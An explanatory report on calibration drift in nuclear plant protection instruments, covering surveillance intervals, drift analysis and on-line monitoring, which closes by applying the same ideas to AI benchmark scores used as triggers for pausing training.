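The table does not isolate the effect of six more months of drift, because Indiana Michigan Power had also replaced its setpoint software with spreadsheets and hand calculations. It used the new results to loosen other allowable values as well. At Unit 2, the low-low level limit became stricter and the low pressurizer pressure limit became looser, while the reverse happened at Unit 1.

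An owner can also keep the old interval, replace the instruments or test more often. In the same application, Indiana Michigan Power proposed calibrating the relays that detect low voltage at the coolant pumps every 184 days instead of every 18 months, and another set of voltage relays every 31 days. At Robinson, technicians already calibrated two tank level transmitters every year, although the license required it only every 18 months. Duke planned to keep the yearly schedule after the license interval changed to 24 months.

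### Whether "rare occasions" is a usable standard

The NRC did not say in 1991 how often is rare, or which limit an instrument has to exceed. Owners have therefore worked out their own definitions. These four cases show how the results compare:

| Instruments | Calibrations beyond the limit | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, all instruments in the drift study | 19 of about 1,160 | 1.6% | FENOC considered this rare |
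| Robinson, coolant flow transmitters | 1 of 72 | 1.4% | The NRC accepted the longer interval |
| Robinson, turbine oil pressure switches | 3 of about 18 | 17% | More than rare, so Duke had to replace the switches |
| Robinson, a pressure indicator for remote shutdown | 2 of 7 | 29% | The NRC accepted the longer interval |

The 18 for the pressure switches is an estimate, from three switches and the six refueling outages that Duke reviewed.

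The indicator had the worst record of the four, but it performs no safety function. Operators need only one of two such indicators, and one was always within tolerance. A looser standard is reasonable for such an instrument than for one that trips the reactor. The pressure switches trip the reactor when oil pressure at the turbine falls too low. Each of the three switches exceeded its allowable value exactly once in seven years. The NRC made replacing them a condition of the amendment, and Duke will check the new switches at each of the next three refueling outages.

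Where a setpoint calculation existed, Duke counted an instrument as exceeding the limit only if it fell outside the calculated as-found tolerance in the unsafe direction. Duke classed two consecutive excesses as more than rare. If an instrument exceeded its allowable value two or more times in the review period, but not consecutively, Duke checked whether it had since corrected the problem. If it had, the earlier cases no longer counted against a longer interval.

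Each of these rules is reasonable, but they all lower the count. In 2012 and 2013, technicians found flow transmitters out of tolerance four times in the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators in an emergency. The errors were −0.875, −0.85, +0.575 and −1.225 percent. All four exceeded the calibration procedure's limit of 0.5 percent, but none counted because the setpoint calculation allowed 1.23 percent. The largest error was within that limit by only 0.005 percent.

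The count of one excess among the 72 flow calibrations also depends on the counting method. In 2010, technicians found a coolant flow transmitter reading high at all five test inputs, which is unsafe because high readings delay a trip on low flow. The plant replaced it, but in 2012 the replacement also read high, by more than the technical specifications allow. The same position in the plant was out of tolerance at two calibrations in a row, but Duke treated them as separate cases because the transmitters were different. Duke suggested that the new transmitter had been settling in, and the next two calibrations were good. Duke may well be right, but if new transmitters tend to shift while they settle, 30 months is a poor choice for the first interval after a replacement.

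A fixed percentage would not solve the problem of small samples. Suppose that drift exceeds a limit in 5 percent of calibrations, the most that a 95/95 bound is meant to allow. Eighteen calibrations would then show no excesses about 40 percent of the time, and three or more about 6 percent of the time. A clean record for one group of switches is therefore weak evidence, and even the three excesses at Robinson could be bad luck. Perry's total of 19 excesses in 1,160 calibrations is much more informative, because it makes a true rate above about 2.4 percent unlikely. But one model could still be much worse than the plant-wide rate. If all 19 excesses had come from a model with 100 calibrations, that model would have exceeded the limit 19 percent of the time.

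A vague standard has some merit. In the 1997 status report that FENOC quotes, NRC staff wrote that a few instruments beyond the allowable value have probably malfunctioned, while frequent cases may mean the setpoint analysis rests on wrong assumptions. An engineer has to look at the causes to tell which explanation applies. Two leaking transmitters out of 200 would satisfy a 5 percent rule but would still be a reason to worry about the other 198.

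Owners can treat "rare occasions" as an instruction to investigate, but not as a pass/fail criterion. They could make it stricter, without setting a percentage for every case, by fixing the limit, direction and grouping of instruments before they count. They could then compare the count with what their own 95/95 bound predicts. They could also treat two exceedances at the same position as a repeat, even if the plant replaced the instrument in between.

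### Plants that control their own test frequencies

Many plants no longer need a license amendment for every interval change. TSTF-425 is a standard license change from the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group. It moves most surveillance intervals out of the technical specifications and into an owner-controlled program, the Surveillance Frequency Control Program. The tests remain in the license. To change an interval, the owner follows NEI 04-10, a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

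Under that method, engineers estimate how much a longer interval would add to the risk. They use the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures could combine to damage the core. A panel of plant experts then considers the estimate along with the test history and other evidence.

The basic effect of the interval is easy to calculate. If a channel fails at a constant rate λ and only a test every T years reveals the failure, the channel is out of action for an average fraction of the time of about

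λT / 2

With one failure per 100 years, this is 0.75 percent for an 18-month interval and 1 percent for 24 months.

Such a risk model normally treats a channel as either working or failed, so a channel that trips at 90.2 instead of 90 still counts as working. The estimated risk can therefore be very small even when the drift is too large for the setpoint calculation. Before extending a calibration interval, engineers still have to project the drift over the new interval and compare it with the allowance, because the program does not change the analytical limit.

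Hope Creek in New Jersey has had such a program since 2011, but when its owner, PSEG Nuclear, wanted 24-month fuel cycles, it applied for an amendment under the 1991 letter instead. The NRC's *Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025) records that Fermi 2 and Prairie Island had taken the same route. Plants probably choose it partly because a single application can cover many tests. PSEG's listed 46 surveillance requirements from its program. The NRC approved the change in July 2025 and exempted this one extension from the program's rules, which any later extension has to follow.

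PSEG based its drift analysis on Revision 2 of the EPRI guideline. For instruments with very few records, its method takes the square root of the sum of the squares of the manufacturer's drift figure, the manufacturer's reference accuracy, and the calibration error. NRC staff checked the method against the 2018 setpoint standard. They also checked the critical values in its outlier and regression tests against the NRC's statistics handbook. The staff had earlier found an error of low safety significance in Revision 1 of the guideline and required owners who used it to supply more information.

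The amendment also extended some intervals from 36 to 48 months, or 60 with the 25 percent extension. The NRC had been stricter at Perry. In 1999 its staff told FENOC that they had not accepted intervals beyond 24 months except as emergency relief, and the company withdrew two requests to go from 60 to 72 months. Those requests concerned a battery test and the spark suppression on a breaker, so the staff's response was not a ruling on instrument drift.

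For Hope Creek tests other than calibrations, PSEG reviewed at least five operating cycles to support extending the interval from 18 to 24 months, but only two to support extending it from 36 to 48 months. Two 18-month cycles cover only one 36-month interval. A history that short can reveal an obvious problem but is hardly enough to show that failures do not become more common with time.

Plants still apply for longer intervals under the 1991 approach. In March 2026 the NRC gave notice that it was considering a license amendment to lengthen surveillance intervals at St. Lucie Unit 1 in Florida, to support 24-month fuel cycles. The NRC proposed to find that the change involves no significant hazards. If it finalizes that finding, it can issue the amendment before any hearing. PolicyRisk's *NRC Greenlights Safe Tweaks for Nuclear Plant Licenses* (2026), a summary of the notice, contains no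 drift figures.

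## How a wrong drift estimate is found after the interval is extended

When a plant moves from 18 to 24 months between calibrations, the first real check of its drift forecast comes about two years later, when technicians calibrate the instruments at the end of the first long cycle. Under its 1991 letter, the NRC expects those results to confirm that drift is within the projected limits. At Grand Gulf, engineers have to repeat the drift analysis if drift exceeds those limits.

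One outage is a weak test, however. Suppose ten of the invented instruments, whose differences had a standard deviation of 0.40 percent of span over 18 months, are now on a 24-month schedule. The owner used the square-root rule and allowed for 1.32 percent drift over up to 30 months, but the drift grows in proportion to time. After 24 months the standard deviation is 0.53 percent, and the chance that any of the ten exceeds 1.32 percent is only about one in eight, so the wrong forecast would probably pass its first check.

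The check is unlikely to catch the error partly because it compares 24 months of drift with a limit meant for 30. Grand Gulf's engineers do this too, since the limits Bryant lists for them are 30-month values. In the invented case, using the square-root limit for 24 months, 1.18 percent, would raise the chance of catching the error to about one in four.

### What happens to each reading at Grand Gulf

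Grand Gulf's owner, Entergy, applied for 24-month cycles in October 2012. Bryant's standard took effect in February 2014 and covers the instruments in 47 setpoint calculations. The tolerances follow TSTF-493, a standard license change from the same industry task force as TSTF-425.

Under TSTF-493, the as-left tolerance may include the reference accuracy, the accuracy of the test equipment and the error in reading that equipment. Bryant's band is stricter because it includes only the reference accuracy. The as-found tolerance is wider than the as-left tolerance because it also has to cover drift. It normally equals the combined errors that the test can reveal, which are reference accuracy, drift and test equipment error.

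Take the invented channel whose owner lowered the trip setpoint to 86.3 percent of span and kept the old as-found tolerance of 1.5 percent. The tolerance then runs from 84.8 to 87.8, and the allowable value is 88. Under the Grand Gulf rules, four possible readings would lead to these actions:

| As-found value | Position | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 87.4 | Within the tolerance | Technicians finish the calibration, and engineers add the readings to the drift database |
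| 87.9 | Above the tolerance, within the allowable value | Technicians reset the channel and report it, and engineers evaluate it and watch for a repeat |
| 84.5 | Below the tolerance, within the allowable value | The same, although this channel would have tripped early |
| 88.3 | Beyond both | Operators treat the channel as potentially inoperable and follow the technical specifications, and engineers check its trend after every later calibration |

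All of this assumes that technicians can bring the channel back within its as-left tolerance. If they can't, engineers consider the device to have malfunctioned and leave its as-found reading out of the drift database.

### From one bad reading to a new drift analysis

When a reading is out of tolerance, engineers first look for an explanation that can justify rejecting an outlier, such as a faulty gauge. If they find one, they document it and close the case.

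If the engineers find none, they examine the last five calibrations of every instrument in the same drift calculation. Several failures in one application, such as containment pressure, may come from a change of scale or test equipment. If the failures extend across the whole set, the engineers add all the data since the last analysis and recalculate the drift. They then use the new figure in the setpoint calculations and derive new as-found tolerances.

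If only one instrument is affected, the plant bases its response on that instrument's own history. After a single failure, the plant inspects the instrument and returns it to service. After two or more failures in five calibrations, it considers replacing the instrument. A healthy instrument that exceeds the tolerance in 5 percent of calibrations has only about a 2 percent chance of failing at least two in five, so this rule seldom leads the plant to consider replacing a healthy one. But on a 24-month schedule, the plant finds the second failure at least two years after the first.

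Engineers who follow these steps in order can stop investigating before they check other instruments of the same model, because a failed instrument or a design deficiency counts as an explanation. They could then miss a shared defect like the Rosemount oil loss.

Bryant does ask engineers to look for wider patterns, and distinguishes four:

| Pattern over repeated calibrations | What it suggests |
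|---|---|
| One instrument misses either tolerance, or drifts in one direction more than predicted | The instrument may fail in the future |
| Most or all instruments on one plant parameter miss either tolerance | The tolerance or drift allowance is too tight for that model, or the model is wrong for the job |
| Most or all instruments of one model miss the as-left tolerance | The tolerance is too tight, or the model is unsuitable |
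| Most or all instruments of one model miss the as-found tolerance | The drift allowance is too small, because the analysis used inadequate data or the instruments are not performing as expected |

If a whole model starts to miss either tolerance after years of good calibrations, engineers also have to consider a common failure.

A wrong drift projection would normally show up as instruments across a whole model falling outside their as-found tolerance. Engineers then review the calibration methods and field conditions. If nothing except the calibration frequency has changed, they consider a shorter interval or, if the setpoint calculation has room, a larger drift allowance.

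The instruments that stay on their old schedule could help with that diagnosis, but Grand Gulf leaves them out of the program. The longer interval would be a likely cause if an instrument model drifted more only on the 24-month schedule, and an unlikely one if it drifted more on both schedules.

### How long a drift analysis stays valid

Engineers at Grand Gulf must enter the readings from a refueling outage into the database within six months. They begin the drift review at about that time and finish it within nine months of the end of the outage, by which time more than a third of the next 24-month cycle has passed. Reports on individual instruments are not delayed for the review.

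In the review, engineers check that every new difference lies within the analyzed drift. They also check whether the average has moved, whether the longest intervals show a shift in one direction, and whether a normal curve still covers the data. Bryant sets no expiry date for a drift analysis, which stands until one of these checks shows a change that engineers judge significant.

They can also recalculate the 95/95 bound from all the data, but old records can hide a change in the new ones. Suppose that 30 records at 18 months have a standard deviation of 0.40 percent, and ten new ones at 24 months have 0.60 percent. The combined bound is about 1.1 percent, within the allowance of 1.32 percent. The ten new records alone give a bound of 2.03 percent, partly because the tolerance factor is larger for a small sample. Neither bound is conclusive, but an engineer who calculates only the combined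 bound would see no reason to investigate.

Plants that control their own test intervals under NEI 04-10 also have to monitor the results. Muhlheim and colleagues explain that these plants need enough tests to provide meaningful data, and that the tests have to be able to reveal early degradation. In current practice, a plant at most doubles an interval in one step and then collects more data.

### Comparing channels during operation

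All these checks require technicians to visit the instrument. On-line monitoring instead uses the instruments' readings while the plant is running. Since several transmitters measure the same quantity, engineers can estimate its true value from the group and see which transmitters deviate from it. They then calibrate only the suspect ones and a few others.

Suppose four pressure transmitters read 73.0, 73.1, 72.9 and 74.2 percent of span. The last one is 0.9 above the average of all four, 73.3, but its own error has raised that average. It is 1.2 above the average of the other three, 73.0. With a limit of 1.0 percent, the transmitter would fail the check only if it were compared with the average of the other three.

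A simple average can also mislead engineers when a faulty instrument drifts toward it. Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025) describes a real failure of this kind in one of four level transmitters on a steam generator. As the transmitter drifted, it seemed to agree with the group better than before. A pattern-recognition model, trained on data from a period when all four were sound, detected the drift. Engineers can also correct for each transmitter's usual offset before comparing readings, or give more weight to readings that agree with one another.

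The method checks a transmitter only at the values the plant reaches. In the invented plant, pressure is normally about 73 percent of span and the trip setpoint is near 87 percent. A constant error shows up at 73 percent, but an error in the slope of the transmitter's response may be small there and larger at 87 percent. Hashemian (2006), in *Plant Application of On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension of Safety-Related Instruments*, cites an EPRI study in which half of all calibration changes involved the slope.

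Engineers therefore also use data from startup and shutdown, when pressures and levels move through a wider range. This does not help with every instrument, since containment pressure, for example, normally stays near zero. A transmitter that normally reads 100 percent may saturate, so upward drift no longer changes its output. Engineers have to exclude such transmitters or consider them case by case.

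### The Sizewell B program

Sizewell B, a pressurized-water reactor on the east coast of England, was the first plant with a fully documented commercial program of this kind. The method suited it well because it has two separate protection systems, each with its own sensors, and typically four to eight sensors measuring each quantity.

The project began in 2001, and at the 2005 outage the plant first skipped calibrations based on the monitoring, starting with one of its four safety channels. Hashemian reports that the plant extended the interval for 70 percent of the candidate transmitters. Another 10 percent qualified, but the plant calibrated them as a precaution. The plan was to eventually calibrate the safety channels in rotation, one at each outage, plus any transmitter that the monitoring flagged. Every transmitter would then be calibrated at least once every eight years.

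The British regulator made it a condition that the plant develop its own expertise instead of relying on a contractor, that human analysts take part in the decisions, and that staff periodically inspect the transmitters and their pressure lines.

For a time Sizewell B ran the monitoring alongside its ordinary calibrations, which allowed a direct comparison. The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* gives the results:

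| Result | Share of calibrations |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and manual calibration agreed | 81.8% |
| Monitoring flagged a transmitter that manual calibration found acceptable | 17.7% |
| Manual calibration found a fault that monitoring had missed | 0.5% |

Most of the disagreements were false alarms, which take some labor to check but leave no bad transmitter in service. The 0.5 percent is a share of all calibrations, and most transmitters had nothing wrong with them, so it understates how often the monitoring missed a transmitter that needed adjustment. The evaluation also cites data from a U.S. plant where about 10 percent of transmitters needed adjustment. If the same was true at Sizewell B, the monitoring missed about one in twenty of them. Some of these apparent misses may have been errors in the manual calibration.

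The comparison comes from Analysis and Measurement Services Corporation (AMS), which did the monitoring analysis for Sizewell B. Hashemian is its president. NRC staff reviewed the company's data, but the company had an interest in the outcome.

### Drift shared by all channels

If all four transmitters drift upward by 1 percent, their average also rises by 1 percent, so comparing each transmitter with the average does not reveal the drift. When NRC staff reviewed the AMS method, they raised this problem and asked for evidence from operating plants.

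AMS compared monitoring results with later calibrations for hundreds of transmitters. It found a few disagreements but no case of a whole group drifting together. None had been seen at Sizewell B in many fuel cycles either. This is good evidence that such drift is uncommon in the transmitters studied, but a defect in a new model or production batch would not appear in old data. The Monticello switches did seem to drift together, although a gauge error could explain that.

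The main safeguard is to keep calibrating some of the transmitters in each group. Sizewell B calibrates at least one per group every cycle. AMS calculates a "backstop" for each group, which is the longest time the plant may go without calibrating any transmitter in that group. The backstop is shorter where the transmitters seem more likely to drift together.

Calibrating one transmitter can also show the error in the others. If technicians find the first transmitter 1 percent high, and the other three had agreed with it to within 0.2 percent, those three must be between 0.8 and 1.2 percent high. But engineers have to draw that conclusion at once. If technicians reset only the first transmitter, so that it correctly reads 73 while the others still read 74, the average becomes 73.75. The only correct transmitter then deviates most from the average and looks like the faulty one.

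A second remedy is to estimate the quantity from a different kind of measurement. In a boiling process, temperature determines pressure, so a thermometer can expose an error that all the pressure transmitters share. More complex models predict each reading from many related sensors. According to the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, these models can detect a common failure during operation. They depend on training data that is free of errors and covers the plant's later operating conditions. If the transmitters already shared an error when engineers collected the data, the model would treat that error as normal.

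According to the same review, comparing channels loses nothing relative to periodic calibration, because periodic calibration can't detect shared drift during operation either. This is true only between outages. Under the old schedule, technicians tested every transmitter at the next outage. A plant that relied on comparison alone, without a backstop or an independent estimate, would lose that check.

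### What the NRC approved and which plants have adopted it

The NRC accepted the general idea of on-line monitoring in 2000 and set 14 requirements for any plant that wanted to use it to calibrate less often. By the end of 2006, no U.S. plant had used it for this purpose. Hashemian explains that many plants had moved their calibrations out of the refueling outage, so they would save less than Sizewell B. Each plant also had to obtain its own license amendment.

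In July 2020, AMS submitted a more specific method in a report sponsored by the Department of Energy (2023). The NRC approved it in August 2021 for pressure, level and flow transmitters. NRC staff noted in their draft evaluation that monitoring for drift can identify 31 of 35 known failure modes. The other four involve thickened fluid inside the transmitter or blocked passages. Ordinary calibration does not test for these either, but engineers can look for a slow response by analyzing the small, rapid fluctuations in the signal.

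The draft has five conditions for plants. An owner must:

- propose the necessary changes to its technical specifications;
- attribute any error to the transmitter until tests show that another device caused it;
- check whether the plant had dropped its response-time tests on the assumption that regular calibrations would continue;
- describe how it will use backstops against shared drift;
- state whether it will use the AMS limits for flagging a transmitter or its own.

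Vogtle 1 and 2 in Georgia were the first U.S. reactors approved to use the method, according to AMS, which now counts six approved units and requests for 11 more. One application, Florida Power & Light's *Fleet License Amendment Request 25-01* (2025), covers seven reactors at Turkey Point, St. Lucie, Point Beach and Seabrook. Florida Power & Light asked the NRC for a decision within a year of accepting the application for review.

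Under the proposed program, technicians must calibrate a flagged transmitter no later than the next refueling outage. They must also calibrate any transmitter that the plant failed to monitor during the cycle. A transmitter flagged early in a cycle could therefore stay in service for many months, unless its error is large enough to make the channel inoperable.

### Self-diagnostics in digital equipment

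Digital protection equipment can correct some of its own drift. Muhlheim and colleagues describe Eagle-21, a Westinghouse system that has replaced analog electronics in several plants. It regularly feeds a high and a low reference signal through each analog input, compares the digital results with the known values, and adjusts its gain and offset if they differ. It also tests its components continuously and puts the channel in the tripped state when it detects certain failures.

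The reference signals enter after the transmitter, so this check cannot find an error in the transmitter. If the transmitter sends a signal for 74 percent when the pressure is 73 percent, Eagle-21 will accurately process the signal for 74 percent. The correction also depends on the reference being accurate, so a shift in the reference would introduce an error into an accurate channel.

Diagnostics do not cover every failure in the electronics either. Muhlheim and colleagues class coverage of 90 to 99 percent as medium, so other tests have to find the failures that make up the remaining 1 to 10 percent of the failure probability. They propose that plants use self-diagnostics in the risk calculations for longer intervals, and possibly in place of some drift analyses. Engineers first have to list the failures that only a surveillance test can reveal, and the plant still needs the results of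 those tests.

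## What drift means for an AI metric that triggers a pause

Suppose an AI company promises to stop training any model that scores 80 percent on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. The promise works much like a protection channel. The score is the trigger metric, 80 percent corresponds to the trip setpoint, and the analytical limit is the level of ability that the company considers too dangerous without further safeguards. But an AI measurement has more parts than a pressure transmitter, and a change in any of them can shift an unchanged model's score.

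### The parts of an AI measurement

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely watched measurement called the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization produces the figure:

| Part | In METR's measurement |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Mostly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person needs |
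| Test software | A program that sets up each task, runs the model and records the result |
| Prompting and tools | Instructions, tools and a limit on the model's output, which METR adjusts on a small separate set of tasks |
| Grading | Automatic scoring, after which people review runs in which the model may have cheated |
| Rule for action | None, because METR only publishes the number |

METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

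chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on half of 2-hour tasks and a third of 4-hour tasks. A company could turn this into a trigger by promising, for example, to pause when h passes 40 hours.

### Four changes that could pass for drift

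For an AI metric, people could use the word "drift" for four different changes. In these invented cases, the benchmark has 500 problems, the trigger is at 80 percent, and the model's score was 74 percent before the change:

| What changes | Example | Closest counterpart in a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| The test method | New test software lets the model keep its notes, and the same model scores 82 | Instrument drift |
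| Test material leaks into training | The model memorizes 120 answers, including about 31 it would have got wrong, and scores 80 | Instrument drift |
| The score reaches its ceiling | Errors in the answer key make 110 problems unsolvable, so no model can score above 78 | A transmitter at the top of its range |
| The danger that a score stands for | With better tools, people can do as much harm with a model at 70 as they once could with one at 80 | A moved analytical limit |

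In the first two cases, the score is off by an amount that engineers could in principle estimate and cover with a margin. A margin for drift does not help in the other two. If the score cannot rise above 78, a trigger set above 78 will never trip. If the score at which the model becomes dangerous has changed, the measurement is accurate but the company is comparing it with the wrong trigger value.

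### A changed method

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI was surprised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

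OpenAI stood to benefit from that result, but the benchmark's own organizers later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a newer model's scores under two setups. In the standard setup, every company's model gets the same simple interface and selects which notes to carry forward. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

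| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A trigger set at 80 percent would have tripped on every adapted run and on none of the standard ones. The effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before acting, changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard setup but only about 3 in the adapted one.

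The gap persisted in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In November 2026, that model scored 100 percent on the adapted setup and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The difference is about 30 percent of the scale, whereas the invented plant reserved 1 percent of span for drift. A company could not cover a difference that large with a margin, so it would have to name the setup in the rule.

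People who compare scores over time can easily mix the two setups. ARC Prize's results page lists 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 in September, a rise of 92 points. On the standard setup, the new model scored 55 points higher, up from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. The change of setup explains only the other 37 points, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is partly right (a harness is the software around the model).

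ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the way to compare models fairly, The Decoder reports, while OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. For a pause trigger, OpenAI's argument is stronger, because the danger depends on what people can do with the model using the best software available. A score from a bare interface can be far too low, and the pause would then come too late. But companies keep improving their software, so the test method for a trigger tied to the best available setup would change with almost every release. ARC Prize now reports both scores, and a company could do the same and pause if either score crossed the limit set for it.

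METR changed its method more gradually. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its collection, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. It also moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute had developed. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
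|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If a company had promised to pause at three hours, GPT-5 would have been below the trigger under the old estimate and above it under the new one. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but this offers limited reassurance. As METR points out, those intervals show how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets here share most of their tasks.

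Scores went down for older models and up for newer ones, so adding a constant to the old scores would not correct them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new tasks also made progress look faster, because the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR separately checked how much switching its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect changed the results. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of this may be chance, since only o3 and GPT-4o had success rates that differed significantly between the two programs. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, the horizons hardly differed. METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation between runs explain most of the revision.

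A score can also change without a new test when the calculation is corrected. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its curve fitting. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less.

Unlike ordinary drift, a change of method happens all at once and usually on purpose. The testers know the date and can often run both versions side by side, so it is easier to handle than a transmitter's slow drift. This only helps if they announce the change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of benchmark results from a research group, carries a notice that the group significantly upgraded its own test setup in February 2026. A company that read its trigger from that page without seeing the notice would have mistaken the upgrade for progress in AI.

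### Leaked test material

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 and used it to track progress in autonomous software engineering as part of its safety framework. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

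OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The reports and fixes are public, and companies train models on public code. To check whether the answers had been in models' training data, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to elicit memorized material. Since GPT-5 had access to the answers, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or details of the problem's wording for at least some problems. Gemini did so from little more than the problem's identification number.

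Such recall shows that the answers leaked, but not how many points the leak added to the score. The audit allows a rough estimate. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, for example because the hidden tests required a name that the bug report never mentioned. In one of these, the model's reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. If leaked knowledge explains all 31, it added 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. The true effect could be smaller, because some of the 31 may have been good guesses, or larger, because leaks may also have helped with ordinary problems.

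The leak resembles a transmitter that slowly drifts high, since the score rises but the ability does not. Upward drift is the safer direction for a pause trigger because it makes the pause come too early. It becomes dangerous if the company responds by raising the trigger for all models, because a model that has not seen the answers could then exceed the intended limit without triggering a pause.

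A plant can assign a drift estimate to an instrument, but the error in an AI benchmark depends on both the test and the model. Two models released in the same week may have been trained on different parts of the test. Testers also cannot reset a benchmark as technicians reset a bistable, because nobody can make published answers secret again.

OpenAI switched to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning revealed fewer and milder leaks. But OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. It also acknowledged that flawed tests can distort the case for a model's safety.

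METR keeps most of its tasks private, which limits leaks, but about 15 percent are public. METR found that leaving out the public tasks usually changes a model's horizon by no more than 5 to 10 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, the horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. That could look like the effect of leaked answers, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR noted that nearly all of the difference came from a few optimization problems, which this model is generally good at. METR's explanation is plausible, but a company with a trigger at 10 hours would still have to decide whether to count those tasks.

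### A score at the end of its range

A pressure transmitter that saturates at the top of its range can still trip the reactor if the setpoint is lower, because the reading reaches the setpoint before it saturates. Similarly, a benchmark that no longer separates models at 99 percent can still trigger a required pause at 80 percent. Saturation is a problem when the trigger is set where the score no longer rises with capability, or when a company uses a low score as evidence that a model is safe.

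A benchmark can reach the top of its usable range well below 100 percent. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Most of the 82 had tests that rejected correct solutions. If models could solve those 82 only by having seen the answers, a model that had not seen them could score at most about 84 percent. A trigger set at 85 percent would then trip only for models that had seen some of the answers.

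The two errors also offset each other, because the faulty tests lower the score and the leaks raise it. A stable score of about 80 percent therefore does not show that either error is small.

On ARC-AGI-3, saturation depends on the setup. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 99.9 and 100 percent on the adapted setup, which hardly separates them. They scored 62.7 and 70.3 percent on the standard setup, which still distinguishes the two models.

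The time horizon has no maximum score, but the longest tasks limit its range. METR's January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions, and the other times were estimates. As of March, no task was longer than 30 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the end of this range. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Triggers at 10 and 40 hours would both fall inside that interval. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

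Near the end of the range, the result also depends more on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. To fit those failures, the curve has to fall slowly, which raises the success it predicts on very long tasks. When METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A company with a trigger at 10 hours would therefore have paused on the actual results but not on the adjusted ones, even though the actual results were weaker. Other reasonable curves gave answers that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

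The time-horizon scale is uneven even in the middle. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin of "one doubling" represents different amounts of progress at different points on the scale, whereas a margin of 1 percent of span on a pressure transmitter is the same number of pounds per square inch anywhere in its range.

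A company could try to avoid these problems by setting its trigger on the speed of progress instead of the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gives some support for this. Treating the human completion times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in them could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But METR's January revision changed the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, so the speed also depends on the choice of tasks. The speed of progress also does not show how capable the models already are.

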